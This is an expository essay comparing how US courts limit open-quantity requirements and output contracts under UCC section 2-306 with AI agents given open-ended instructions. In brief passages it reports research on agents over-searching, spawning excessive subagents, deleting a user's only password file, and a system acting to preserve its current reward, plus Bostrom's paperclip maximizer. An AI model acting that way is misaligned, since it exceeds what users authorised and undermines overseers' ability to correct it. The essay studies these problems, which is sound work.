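# How Courts Limit Promises With No Stated Quantity, and What This Suggests for AI Agents Given Open-Ended Instructions

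## Promises and instructions that leave out how much

Commercial contracts often leave the quantity of goods open. In a requirements contract, the buyer agrees to buy whatever its business needs from one seller. In an output contract, the seller agrees to deliver everything it produces to one buyer. Lawyers call both open-quantity contracts because one side determines the amount after signing. American courts have rules that limit that side's choice. Some artificial intelligence researchers have turned to contract law and the economics of contracts for help deciding what an AI system should do when a person gives it a goal without saying how much is enough.

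Suppose a factory agrees to buy all the steel wire it requires for five years at $10 a coil, and in the third year the market price reaches $20. Every coil it orders is now worth $10 more than it costs. If p is the contract price, m the market price and q the quantity, the factory's advantage is (m − p) × q, which grows with q. The word "requires" limits the quantity somewhat, since wire that the factory resells is hardly wire it needs. But the factory decides how large a plant to run and what to make in it, so it has a good deal of control over its requirements.

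Someone might tell an AI agent (a program built around a language model that can search, edit files and take other steps on its own) to "make paperclips" or "collect sources" on a subject, without saying how many. The paperclip example comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Bostrom (2003). In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a superintelligence whose top goal was to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which turned the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Unlike "make paperclips", that goal did include a quantity, "as many as possible". But a system built to maximize a count of paperclips will treat the two goals alike, whereas an office worker told to "make paperclips" would probably make a boxful and stop. Bostrom also suggested that people could use a superintelligence to work out the real intention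 behind a request, which is close to what a judge does with the factory's contract.

### Amount and effort

Each case leaves open both the amount and the effort to spend. The amount is how many coils the factory may order, or how many sources the user wants. As for effort, the factory could work hard to keep its plant busy or let orders dwindle, and its need for wire would rise or fall accordingly. The agent could run three searches or three thousand. Setting the amount does not settle the effort, since an agent asked for exactly ten sources can still go on checking them indefinitely.

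The effort gap already causes trouble in working systems. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes the company's engineers on early versions of their research tool, which launched 50 subordinate agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for nonexistent sources. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured the same tendency. They raised the number of searches available to OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept climbing. Searching also made models worse at recognizing questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Across nine models, the share of these questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from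 27.7% without search to 22.0% with it.

The agents often carry on even when they can tell that a search is going nowhere. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that the researchers could break on purpose. Wherever the researchers recorded an agent's verdicts, it labelled the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one, though it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer there. The basic prompt did not mention that steps were limited, so some persistence was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 5 partly tied its stopping to the evidence without any prompting, so the gap between judging and stopping may narrow as models improve. Still,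 most of these agents lacked a rule for stopping once they had judged the results useless.

Evidence on the other gap, what and how much the user wants, comes from research agents that write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. The users rewrote a query after seeing an answer in 203 cases, and in 176 of these they added information missing from the first attempt. Most often they added scope, such as a time period or a place (45%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and ran three agents on both versions. The answers to the stripped questions fitted the citations as well as before but met the user's needs less well. The agents searched more broadly and filled the gaps from what they had learned in training, mostly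 without asking. The percentages come from only three users, but the comparison of full and stripped questions does not depend on them.

Such a request is an underspecified instruction, meaning that several amounts or courses of action would satisfy its wording. The principal is the person who gives the instruction and on whose behalf the agent acts. An implied bound is a limit that the principal did not state but would expect the agent to keep. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer it. They call an action "overeager" if the agent takes it while doing an innocent task and it goes beyond what the user authorized, expressly or by implication. An agent can be overeager even if it finishes the task. One of their examples is deleting the only copy of a password file during a tidy-up.

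### What the Code supplies

For sales of goods, the main American rule is section 2-306 of the Uniform Commercial Code (the Code), the model statute that governs such sales in nearly every US state. The section is an example of gap filling, which means supplying a term that a contract leaves out. Much of the Code's gap filling uses default rules, which are terms the law supplies when the parties have not agreed otherwise. The New York State Senate's text of the section, *Output, Requirements and Exclusive Dealings*, follows the usual wording and has two subsections.

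Under subsection (1), if a contract measures quantity by the buyer's requirements or the seller's output, the quantity is the actual requirements or output that occur in good faith. But neither party may demand or deliver a quantity "unreasonably disproportionate" to a stated estimate or, if there is none, to any normal or otherwise comparable earlier quantity. The factory's order therefore faces two separate tests, one of honesty and fair dealing and one of proportion, and it can pass the first and fail the second. The subsection gives no percentage or multiple, so courts have had to work out case by case what counts as unreasonable.

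Between merchants, good faith includes honesty and following reasonable standards of fair dealing in the trade, according to CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a collection of the drafters' explanatory notes. Courts also use good faith to test why a party chose an amount. The drafters' comment on section 2-306, which the D.C. Council prints with the District of Columbia's version, describes a situation similar to the steel wire case. It treats normal expansion of a plant as within the contract and sudden expansion as outside it. One factor in telling them apart is whether the market price has risen greatly above a fixed contract price. The comment describes a stated estimate as a center around which the parties expect the quantity to vary. A minimum or maximum in the contract shows how far they meant it to vary.

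Subsection (2) deals with effort only in exclusive dealing. When a seller and a buyer agree to deal exclusively in some kind of goods, the seller must use best efforts to supply them and the buyer must use best efforts to promote their sale, unless they agree otherwise. An effort clause is a promise to try rather than a promise of a result, and this one binds the parties even if they never wrote it. The comment explains best efforts as reasonable diligence and adds that the principal should not supply rival dealers inside the exclusive territory. The steel-wire factory uses up what it buys and has nothing to promote. For a buyer like that, any duty to keep its needs up must come from good faith under subsection (1). The two subsections therefore match the two gaps only roughly.

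### Empty promises and their uses

Lawyers once objected that such contracts were too indefinite, since a court cannot enforce a promise to deliver an unknown number of coils. They also objected that the contracts lacked mutuality. A contract has to bind both sides, and a buyer who may order as much or as little as it likes has arguably promised nothing, in which case the seller should be free to walk away too. The drafters' comment answers both objections by relying on the duty of good faith. The quantity is definite enough because it means what a particular business actually needs in good faith. The buyer is bound because it must run that business by the standards of its trade, so that its needs stay close to a reasonably foreseeable figure.

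According to a note to Kansas's version, published by the state's Office of Revisor of Statutes, the buyer must also promise to buy only from this seller, because otherwise it could take all its business elsewhere and would have given up nothing. The old objections still came up after states adopted the Code. Gulf Oil raised both against a contract to supply an airline's jet fuel, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected them in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1975).

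Businesses accept the uncertainty because the open quantity is useful to them. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, a 1949 antitrust decision. A buyer gets an assured supply, protection against price rises, and known costs to plan around, and doesn't need to store large stocks of a product for which its demand fluctuates. A seller spends less on selling and gets a predictable market, which is most valuable to a newcomer deciding how much to invest. The Court still held the contracts in that case unlawful because they shut competitors out of a large part of the market. It also noted that the contracts didn't give dealers known costs, because the price moved with the company's posted price. A fixed price does give a buyer known costs, but it also makes over-ordering profitable when the market rises.

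Something similar seems true of a person who asks an agent to collect sources. If they knew how many good sources existed, they would need the agent less. A number picked in advance would often be wrong, and people delegate partly so that the amount can depend on what the agent finds.

### Where the comparison comes from

The link between contract gaps and AI goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by a computer scientist and a law professor (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019). The paper starts with what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align agent and principal perfectly, but nobody can write one. The paper compares it with a reward function, which assigns a value to an AI system's actions and their results, and which the system is trained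 to score well on. Designers cannot write a complete reward function either, and the paper matches the reasons for this with the reasons contracts are incomplete.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | The designer cannot either, and side effects follow |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
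| Nobody can describe some variables, or verify them to an enforcer | Nobody yet knows how to implement some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave it to a third party to complete the contract if they fall out | The designer leaves completion to a third party |
| A party holds something back for strategic reasons | The designer holds something back on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

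Several of these gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that people may leave a contract incomplete even when they could complete it, because they expect better information later. Parties who leave a quantity open usually do so for this reason. Contracts and reward functions match least closely in the fifth row, because the third party for a contract is normally a court, and it isn't obvious who would fill that role for a reward function while an agent is at work.

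The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in the reward function mentions vases. A human mover whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around it. The paper attributes this difference to law and custom, which supply implied terms that the parties never wrote. The mover knows that an employer, or ultimately a court, would hold whoever broke the vase responsible. The paper concludes that alignment research should work on building AI that can likewise connect an incomplete instruction to the surrounding rules that complete it.

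The vase example involves a missing prohibition rather than a missing quantity, but it extends easily to quantities. A robot rewarded for each box it carries might buy more boxes to carry, or search the attic all night in case one is left, which a human mover paid by the box would not do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a warning from economics that strong rewards for the part of a job that is easy to measure can make the agent neglect the rest. For example, rewarding an agent for the number of sources it finds could easily produce a long list of poor ones.

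Their argument concerns the reward function, which a developer sets during training, whereas a user types "collect sources" afterwards. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. It treats either the developer or the user as the principal, and the user's prompt as itself the offer of an incomplete contract. Both the reward function and the prompt can then have gaps, and problems from the first may carry over to the second. For example, if a model learned in training to write long answers because they scored higher, a user who asks it a question without specifying a length will get an answer that is too long. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds a further parallel between the implied authority of a human agent and the attempt to align AI with values that nobody can fully specify, though it also argues that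 computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties. Conversely, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) urges the law to use language models to fill gaps in contracts between people.

Contracts and instructions to AI agents are incomplete for similar reasons, so it makes sense to look at how courts fill the gaps. But the same remedies may not work for an AI system, which cannot be sued and has no trade to learn customs from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a research agenda and do not report an experiment in which a model supplied the missing term.

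## Deciding whether to supply a missing quantity at all

Section 2-306 of the Code applies only if a contract measures the quantity by someone's requirements or output. Many commercial documents list the parts, the price and the delivery terms but include no such measure. A court must then choose between supplying an amount and enforcing only what the parties wrote down. The choice matters most when prices change. If the wire factory's supplier can show that the contract has no quantity term, it can stop selling at $10 a coil when the market reaches $20.

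### A missing price and a missing quantity

The Code treats a missing price and a missing quantity in opposite ways. Under section 2-305, parties who intend to make a sale can do so without settling the price. If they said nothing about it, the price is a reasonable one at the time for delivery. If they intended not to be bound until they agreed on a price, and never did, there is no contract. Cohen (1998), in *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law*, calls this section a good example of a default rule because the parties can opt out even of having the gap filled.

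Section 2-201, the Code's statute of frauds, governs quantity. It makes larger sales of goods unenforceable without a signed writing, and Michigan's version covers sales for $1,000 or more. The writing can omit or misstate other terms, but nobody can enforce the contract "beyond the quantity of goods shown" in it. The Michigan Supreme Court therefore explained in *MSSC Inc v. Airboss Flexible Products Co* (2023) that quantity is the only essential term. If the writing shows 40 coils and the buyer testifies that the parties orally agreed on 60, the court enforces 40. If it shows no quantity, the buyer cannot supply one with parol evidence, which is evidence from outside the document.

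A requirements contract never states a number, but it can still have a quantity term. The court gave the example of a market owner who agrees to buy "all my apples" from one orchard at $3 a bushel. "All" is a quantity term, even though nobody knows how many bushels that will be. If the owner promises only to pay $3 a bushel for apples, there is no quantity term, because the promise leaves open how much of the market's fruit will come from this orchard. Once the writing contains a quantity term, outside evidence can help determine the amount. In an earlier Michigan case about a sale of "all wood sawable", the parties could use such evidence to show which land they meant.

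The quantity is the buyer's eventual needs multiplied by the share of them it promises to buy from this seller. The needs can stay unknown until the orders come in, but the writing has to state the share. Michigan's courts now disagree about whether that share can be a range.

### Why a court might refuse to fill the gap

*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) gave the best-known explanation of the difference between price and quantity. The usual view was that courts should fill a gap with whatever the parties would have agreed on if they had discussed it. Scholars call this a majoritarian default, and it saves people from writing out terms that nearly everyone wants. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law sometimes does better with a default that the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default. Because staying silent would leave someone with a bad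 result, they have a reason to write a term of their own.

A party may withhold private information during negotiations in the hope of a better deal. Stone explains in *Democratic Defaults* (2026) that a default that hurts that party can bring the information out. The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken crankshaft. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a mill owner who wants to be covered for such losses has to tell the carrier how much depends on the delivery, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

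When the quantity is missing, the court lacks the information to supply it. Ayres and Gertner noted that the parties would hardly have wanted a quantity of zero, since people don't negotiate a sale in order to sell nothing. They explained the zero-quantity rule by comparing what it costs the parties to state a term with what it costs a court to work it out later. A judge can estimate a reasonable price from what other people paid for similar goods, but other people's quantities are much less help, because the right amount depends on how much one more unit is worth to this buyer and how much it costs this seller to make. The judge would have to reconstruct both. The parties could have written the number down at very little cost, and the threat of getting nothing encourages them to do so.

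Eric Posner rejected the whole category of penalty default rules in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), arguing that the supposed examples have other explanations. Some are easy to find for the quantity rule. Cohen notes that a court might presume that parties who leave too many gaps never meant to make a contract, in which case refusing to enforce it respects their wishes. Stone observes that parties may rationally prefer no enforcement to a guess by a poorly informed court. On either account, zero is roughly what the parties would choose, so it isn't a penalty. Section 2-201 also has the ordinary purpose of protecting people from false claims about oral deals.

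Ayres replied in the same year with *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. The disagreement is partly about whether a rule must be designed as a penalty default to count as one. A rule meant to prevent false claims can push people to write quantities down even if its drafters didn't intend that. How far it does so is an empirical question. As Stone says of penalty defaults generally, it depends on what the parties want and what it costs them to contract around the rule. Michigan's car-parts industry is a good place to look, because the companies have lawyers and a single word, such as "all", can supply the missing quantity.

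### The Michigan car-parts cases

Carmakers buy assemblies such as suspension systems from "Tier-1" suppliers, which buy parts from "Tier-2" suppliers. A buyer at either level usually sends an umbrella purchase order that fixes the price for as long as the carmaker builds the vehicle. It then uses "releases" to order specific quantities for specific dates. If the supplier's costs rise, it may try to escape the fixed price by challenging the quantity term.

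In *Cadillac Rubber v. Tubular Metal Systems* (2020), the buyer had committed to buy between one part and 100% of its requirements, so its share could be almost anything. The Michigan Court of Appeals still found a requirements contract, and it reviewed its reasoning in *FCA US LLC v. Kamax Inc* (2025). A buyer need not promise all its business to one seller, and the Code allows an indefinite quantity because the buyer must act in good faith. The companies in *Cadillac Rubber* had also dealt with each other on these terms since 2012. Michigan law is looser on exclusivity than the Kansas note described earlier, which requires the buyer to promise to buy only from this seller.

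The purchase order in *Airboss* did not specify any share of the buyer's needs. MSSC made suspension systems for Fiat Chrysler and bought parts from Airboss under a purchase order labeled "blanket". In the order, MSSC estimated its annual volume but said it could not guarantee the estimate. The arrangement worked for about six years. In 2019 Airboss began losing money on six of the 42 parts it made for MSSC, more than $1 million a year by its own account, and in December it gave notice that it would stop taking orders the following March. MSSC sued. The lower courts sided with MSSC, treating "blanket" as an imprecise quantity term, and the trial court also relied on the companies' history of dealing.

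The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The word "blanket" did not indicate any share of MSSC's needs, and MSSC could have sent releases for zero parts and bought everything from a competitor without breaking the agreement. MSSC argued that its duty of good faith made up for the missing quantity term. The court answered that every contract carries this duty, so on MSSC's argument no contract could fail for lack of a written quantity. It called the arrangement a release-by-release contract. The umbrella terms govern each release the seller accepts, but either side can stop dealing once it has performed the releases already accepted. The court expressly left open whether "one part to 100%" is a quantity term, but noted that an unpublished decision, *Acemco*, had held that "any" quantity is no quantity at all.

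Federal judges read *Airboss* strictly. In *Higuchi Int'l Corp. v. Autoliv ASP, Inc*, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Judge Clay considered purchase orders for seatbelt parts "issued to cover" Autoliv's requirements. Clay found that the phrase might mean only that the orders concerned Autoliv's needs. Other sentences seemed to use "requirements" to mean "releases", and another relieved Autoliv of any obligation for parts it had not specifically released. The court would not infer a promise to buy all the parts Autoliv needed from the supplier. Autoliv had to show that the orders set a clear and precise share of its needs, so the supplier only had to show that the wording was ambiguous. Clay acknowledged that this might look harsh, but Autoliv had drafted the orders by itself and could easily have written a requirements contract.

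The quantity term in *Kamax* was a range with a real minimum. The carmaker FCA, part of Stellantis, bought about 180 kinds of fasteners from Kamax under orders for "approximately 65%-100% of our requirements", and said that in practice it bought all of those fasteners from Kamax. In late 2023 Kamax announced that it would raise its prices and stop delivering at the old ones. The trial court ordered it to keep supplying FCA. The Michigan Court of Appeals upheld that order in May 2025, reasoning that *Airboss* had not overruled *Cadillac Rubber* and that a range, though nonspecific, is still a quantity that outside evidence can explain.

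By then a federal judge had read the same words the other way. In March 2025, Judge Levy held that "approximately 65%–100%" was too imprecise to bind a different FCA supplier, MacLean-Fogg, as Crowell & Moring's *Release-By-Release* (2025) describes. According to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Federal trial court rules that standard Stellantis contract terms do not create an enforceable requirements contract*, the ruling probably let the suppliers keep about $3.9 million that the carmaker had paid under protest. Judge Levy acknowledged that a state court might have decided differently, and one did in a case between the same two companies. In that case, Judge Michael Warren compared the supplier's view of *Cadillac Rubber* to the limbless black knight in a Monty Python film, but held that he could not disregard the decision. Butzel's *Cadillac Rubber Lives On, and so too do the Basic Canons* (2026)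 quotes the passage.

### Whether a range is a promise

In October 2025, the Michigan Supreme Court agreed to hear *Kamax* and asked for arguments on whether *Cadillac Rubber* was still good law and whether the 65–100% wording satisfied section 2-201.

The State Bar of Michigan Business Law Section, in its *Amicus Brief in FCA v Kamax* (2026), criticized the one-part clause for creating two quantities, because the buyer must take only one part while the seller must deliver everything the buyer orders. Section 2-201 limits enforcement to the quantity in the writing, and the Section argued that this quantity must be the same for both sides. It also argued that the clause doesn't fit the drafters' description of a stated estimate as a center around which orders vary, since a range from one part to everything has no center. The Section's council adopted the brief by five votes to four, with five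 abstentions, and could not agree on a position about a range of 65–100%.

The two ranges expose the buyer to very different losses. Suppose the wire factory needs 1,000 coils and the contract price is $10. If the market price falls to $5, a factory bound to buy 65% of its needs must take 650 coils and pays $3,250 more than it would elsewhere. Under a one-part clause, it could take a single coil and lose $5, unless good faith prevents it from buying the rest elsewhere. If the market price rises to $20, both factories can order all 1,000 coils and save $10,000. The one-part buyer therefore gets nearly all of the protection against a price rise with almost none of the risk of a fall.

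In practice the buyer's freedom is more limited than this. Magna International and Detroit Diesel, in their *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), cite an article saying that approving a new supplier and moving the tooling can take weeks or months, during which the buyer may run out of parts. Both companies buy on one-part-to-100% terms, which they describe as industry practice. They argue that these lawsuits are really about price, that suppliers know how many parts they are meant to deliver, and that a ruling for Kamax would open thousands of contracts to renegotiation at once. They also cite section 2-204(3), under which a sale with open terms is valid if the parties meant to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy.

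The suppliers in *Airboss*, *Higuchi* and *Kamax* all wanted higher prices, but a supplier's motive for leaving doesn't tell a court what the buyer promised. The 65% floor looks like a real commitment, while the single-part minimum doesn't. A rule that accepted only the floor would be easy to defend, but the Court of Appeals upheld the floor by relying on its earlier approval of the single-part minimum.

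The Michigan Supreme Court never got to decide. The parties settled on confidential terms, as Foley & Lardner report in *FCA v. Kamax*, and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. In its order of April 22, 2026, in *FCA US, LLC v Kamax Mexico S de RL de CV*, the Michigan Supreme Court did so and vacated its own decision to hear the case. It did not vacate the Court of Appeals' judgment, which therefore stands. A fixed percentage now works in either court system, according to Butzel's *Airboss*, a practical guide to the law after the dismissal. Either range is probably enforceable in state court and less likely to be in federal court. (The guide calls the Court of Appeals' *Kamax* decision unpublished and so not binding, but the court marked it for publication.)

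The cases give some support to each side of the argument over penalty defaults. The *Airboss* court said the parties had chosen flexibility over certainty, which fits Posner's view. Clay's reasoning in *Higuchi* is closer to Ayres and Gertner's, since the buyer controlled the drafting and lost because it had not been clear. But the rule has had limited success in getting buyers to name a share. Magna and Detroit Diesel were still defending one-part-to-100% terms more than two and a half years after *Airboss*. Buyers like them want to keep their options open, not save the effort of writing "all", and they have little to lose while state courts go on enforcing the wider range.

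### What each response costs

Anyone carrying out an incomplete contract or instruction can fill the gap, act only on the stated part, or send the question back. An AI agent told to "collect sources" has the same options as the Michigan judges.

Filling the gap requires information about what the other person wants. A court can easily find a market price, but the best evidence of a missing quantity is usually the history between the parties. In *Airboss*, six years of orders would have given the trial court a plausible idea of MSSC's usual share. Collecting and arguing over such evidence takes time, and the court may still get it wrong. Generous gap filling also affects future contracts. Cohen compares it to insurance, because parties who can count on a court to rescue them have less reason to write clearly. An agent can guess a missing term in seconds from a user's earlier requests, and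 a later section considers how well models recover terms that people leave out.

Acting only on the stated part requires much less information and causes little delay. In *Airboss* it meant honoring only the releases that the supplier had accepted. The loss falls on whoever was relying on the rest, such as a factory that scheduled production around parts that stop arriving. An agent told to "collect sources, starting with these two papers" could fetch the two papers and stop. It would not do too much, but the user probably wanted more. If the instruction is just "collect sources", the agent has no stated amount to fall back on, and it would be useless if it treated the missing number as zero.

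Sending the question back gets the answer from someone better placed to give it, but it means waiting. In *Detroit Diesel v. Martinrea*, a dispute over transmission parts and a "1 part to 100%" clause, the federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court in March 2025 whether the clause was enforceable. More than a year later, after the *Kamax* appeal ended, one of the parties asked the judge to send the question again, according to Honigman's *With Kamax's Dismissal, Michigan Supreme Court Declines Opportunity to Resolve Questions*. The state court had still not answered it when Honigman wrote.

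Going back to the parties can be quicker, since they know what they meant or can agree on something new. FCA and Kamax, for example, eventually settled. Stone thinks courts should make agreement easier by choosing defaults that give the parties a fair starting point for discussions and a reasonably just result if those discussions fail. However, a private settlement leaves the next buyer and supplier with the same uncertainty.

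The judge in *Detroit Diesel* also had to decide what should happen during the wait. Detroit Diesel said that without the parts it would have to lay off 100 people immediately and another 900 within a few weeks (Transport Topics, *Court Preserves Detroit Transmission Housing Supply Line*). The judge ordered Martinrea to keep shipping. Such an order depends partly on which side seems likely to win, so he needed a provisional answer to the question he was about to send away. A user at the keyboard can tell an agent how many sources to collect far faster than a court can rule (the section on inferring limits covers when asking is worth the interruption). But if the user has gone home for the night, the agent still has to decide whether to keep searching until morning.

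## Setting a ceiling: when a demand is too large

Once a contract has a quantity term, the supplier cannot simply walk away, but it can still object that a particular order is too big. Suppose the wire factory usually orders about 1,000 coils a year and asks for 2,500 in the year when the market price doubles. A court deciding whether the supplier must deliver them works through roughly four questions. It looks for a baseline, measures how far the order departs from it, asks what caused the departure, and asks whether the supplier could have seen it coming. The first two come from the wording of section 2-306, and judges have added most of the detail on the other two. (Unusually small orders get different treatment, which the next section covers.)

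### Baselines and growing plants

If the contract gives an estimate, courts use it as the baseline instead of past quantities. So if the factory's contract mentions "about 1,500 coils a year", its order for 2,500 is 1.67 times the baseline, even though it is 2.5 times what the factory has been ordering.

The cause of a larger demand matters most when the buyer's business has grown, because the drafters' comment on section 2-306 allows for normal expansion but not sudden expansion. The extra coils are probably within the contract if the wire factory adds a second shift because its customers want more fencing, but probably not if it builds a second production hall as soon as the market price reaches $20. The comment, as the D.C. Council prints it, applies the same idea when the whole business is sold. If the contract continues, the new owner's requirements are still measured by the plant's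 normal operation before the sale, so a large manufacturer could not buy the factory and use the cheap contract to supply all its other work.

This distinction is hard to apply because price and need often rise together for innocent reasons. A building boom could double the price of wire and also bring the factory more orders for fencing, so a sharp rise in the market price doesn't settle the question. The comment also cites a 1939 dispute between a gas company and a cement maker as an example of a variation that was extreme but still reasonable.

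### Orange and Rockland's oil

In December 1969 the oil company Amerada Hess agreed to supply the fuel oil that Orange and Rockland Utilities required at its Lovett power station in Tompkins Cove, New York. The contract fixed the price at $2.14 a barrel until at least the end of September 1974. It also gave yearly estimates of those requirements, which the utility had prepared a year earlier for its own budget. The estimates were based on Lovett running mainly on natural gas, and the utility reserved the right to burn as much gas as it chose. These facts come from *Orange & Rockland Utilities, Inc. v. Amerada Hess Corp* (Margett, 1977), an opinion of New York's Appellate Division. The court applied New Jersey's version of the Code because the parties had chosen New Jersey law.

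Oil prices began to climb within five months. The market price was between $2.65 and $2.73 on April 24, 1970, above $3 a week later, and above $4 by the end of October. Meanwhile the utility kept raising its forecast for the year. On April 16 it told Hess to expect well over 300,000 barrels more than the estimate of 1,750,000, or about 1.2 times the estimate. Eight days later the figure was 1.4 times, and by May 22 it was nearly 1.6 times. The highest demand was for 2,766,000 barrels, which is 1.58 times the estimate. (The opinion also describes the final forecast, in June, as about 63% above the estimate, which doesn't quite match.)

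When the two companies met on May 22, the utility's president allegedly explained that it could make more money by selling its gas than by burning it. Hess refused the new quantities but offered the original estimate plus 10%, and it delivered that much for the rest of 1970. In October, Hess proposed a minimum, a maximum and a price that would stay 65 cents below the market. The utility ignored the proposal. It was better off taking the estimated quantity at $2.14 and buying the rest elsewhere at the full market price.

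| Year | Contract estimate (barrels) | Oil used at Lovett (barrels) | Use ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,750,000 | 2,294,845 | 1.31 |
| 1971 | 1,380,000 | 3,145,993 | 2.28 |
| 1972 | 1,500,000 | 3,325,037 | 2.22 |
| 1973 (nine months) | 1,125,000 | 2,401,979 | 2.14 |

The contract ended a year early, in October 1973, when a new environmental rule restricted this grade of oil. By then the utility had sued Hess for the difference between what it had spent on oil and what it would have spent if Hess had delivered everything at $2.14 a barrel. In 1971 alone, the utility bought 1,844,947 barrels from other suppliers. The market price that year was at least $4 a barrel, so the utility paid at least $1.86 more for each one, or about $3.4 million in total.

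The court decided the dispute over 1970 on good faith and found two causes for the extra demand. The first was a nearly sixfold rise in "nonfirm" sales of electricity, meaning unpredictable sales to other utilities, from 67,867 megawatt-hours in 1969 to 390,017 in 1970. The budget behind the estimates had left out such sales, and generating the additional power took the equivalent of about 515,000 barrels of oil. According to Margett, these sales in effect made the state's other utilities "silent partners to the contract". The second cause was a plan to release gas equivalent to 542,000 barrels to a supplier. Four days after Hess refused the larger quantities, an internal memo recommended dropping this plan because of the refusal. Together the two causes account for about 1.06 million barrels, slightly more than the excess the utility had demanded.

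The causes were less clear after 1970. Extra power sales accounted for about 485,000 of the 1,766,000 barrels above the estimate in 1971, and about 302,000 of the 1,825,000 in 1972. Much of the rest seemed to come from a drop in the utility's gas supply. Gas was scarce nationally, but the utility called no witness who could connect the shortage to its own supply. The court declined to guess at the reason and turned to the second test in section 2-306, whether the quantities were "unreasonably disproportionate" to the estimates.

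No court had yet interpreted that phrase. Before the Code, courts had generally treated an estimate as something the parties included for convenience, with no legal effect. Margett reasoned that the new phrase had to mean something different from bad faith, or the legislature would not have needed it. It therefore limits the seller's risk even if the buyer is completely honest. A demand has to be unreasonable in view of what the parties expected, as well as large, and the opinion lists five factors for deciding this:

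1. how far the requirements exceed the estimate;
2. whether the seller had any reasonable basis for predicting the increase;
3. how far the market price exceeds the contract price;
4. whether that rise in the market price was itself fortuitous;
5. why the requirements increased.

Nearly all of these factors counted against the utility. Its oil use in 1971, 1972 and 1973 was more than double the estimates, the market price had more than doubled by March 1971, and the utility hadn't properly explained the fall in its gas supply. Only the fourth factor was uncertain, because there was no evidence about whether Hess could have anticipated the rise in oil prices. The court also found that Hess had no reasonable basis for predicting so large an increase in quantity. It thought the right to burn more gas suggested, if anything, that oil use would fall below the estimates. That inference is questionable,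 because a seller who knows that its customer can switch fuels might expect it to burn more oil when oil becomes cheap relative to gas.

The utility argued that its requirements over the whole contract were less than twice the total of the estimates. This was correct, since the figures in the table add up to 11.2 million barrels used and 5.8 million estimated, a ratio of 1.94. But the court considered the later years separately and rejected the idea that a buyer may always take up to double the estimate. It held that in these circumstances any demand for more than double the estimate was unreasonably disproportionate. It added that double was not an "inflexible yardstick" for other cases.

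### Eastern's jet fuel

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida faced a similar complaint in 1975. Gulf Oil accused Eastern Air Lines of manipulating its requirements through "fuel freighting", which means filling up at airports where fuel is cheap in order to buy less where it is expensive. Eastern's orders at a Gulf station could therefore rise or fall with Gulf's price, which sounds like the behavior that good faith is supposed to prevent.

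The court found no bad faith, because airlines had always bought fuel this way and Gulf knew it. Over 30 years of dealing with Gulf, Eastern's orders had varied with the weather, the schedule, the size of the aircraft, the captain's judgment and the price. Eastern once asked for 500,000 additional gallons in a month at one station. At another, its yearly purchases rose from under 2 million gallons to over 3 million. Gulf objected to neither, and it first complained about freighting after the lawsuit began. The contract contained an estimate for only one city, Gainesville, so the court relied mainly on the parties' history and the customs of the trade as a baseline. The disputed orders were within the usual range of variation.

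Eastern also had limited room to exploit the price, because its planes had to keep to their schedules and uncontradicted testimony suggested that opportunities for freighting were rare. The court noted that section 2-306 would still allow a seller to refuse an excessive demand without ending the rest of the contract.

Price was behind this lawsuit too. The companies had tied the price of jet fuel to the published price of one crude oil, West Texas Sour. In 1973 the US government began controlling the price of "old" oil but not other oil, and the published figure showed only the controlled price. It stayed at about $5 a barrel while uncontrolled oil rose from about $5 to $11. In March 1974 Gulf demanded a higher price and threatened to cut Eastern off within fifteen days. But Eastern's orders had fluctuated long before this price gap appeared, whereas Orange and Rockland's new power sales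 began when its contract oil became cheap, and the court concluded that the contract had caused those sales.

### Why no multiple marks the limit

Orange and Rockland lost its case over a 1970 demand for 1.58 times its estimate, while the court in Eastern's case treated an increase to more than 1.5 times the previous year's purchases at one station as ordinary business. The comparison is rough, since one number covers a whole power plant and the other a single airport. But a rule that allowed demands up to a fixed multiple, say 1.5 or 2, would have given the wrong answer in at least one of these cases. Businesses also vary in how much their needs normally fluctuate, so a doubling that might be a busy month for an airline at a small airport might be a complete change of business for a power station.

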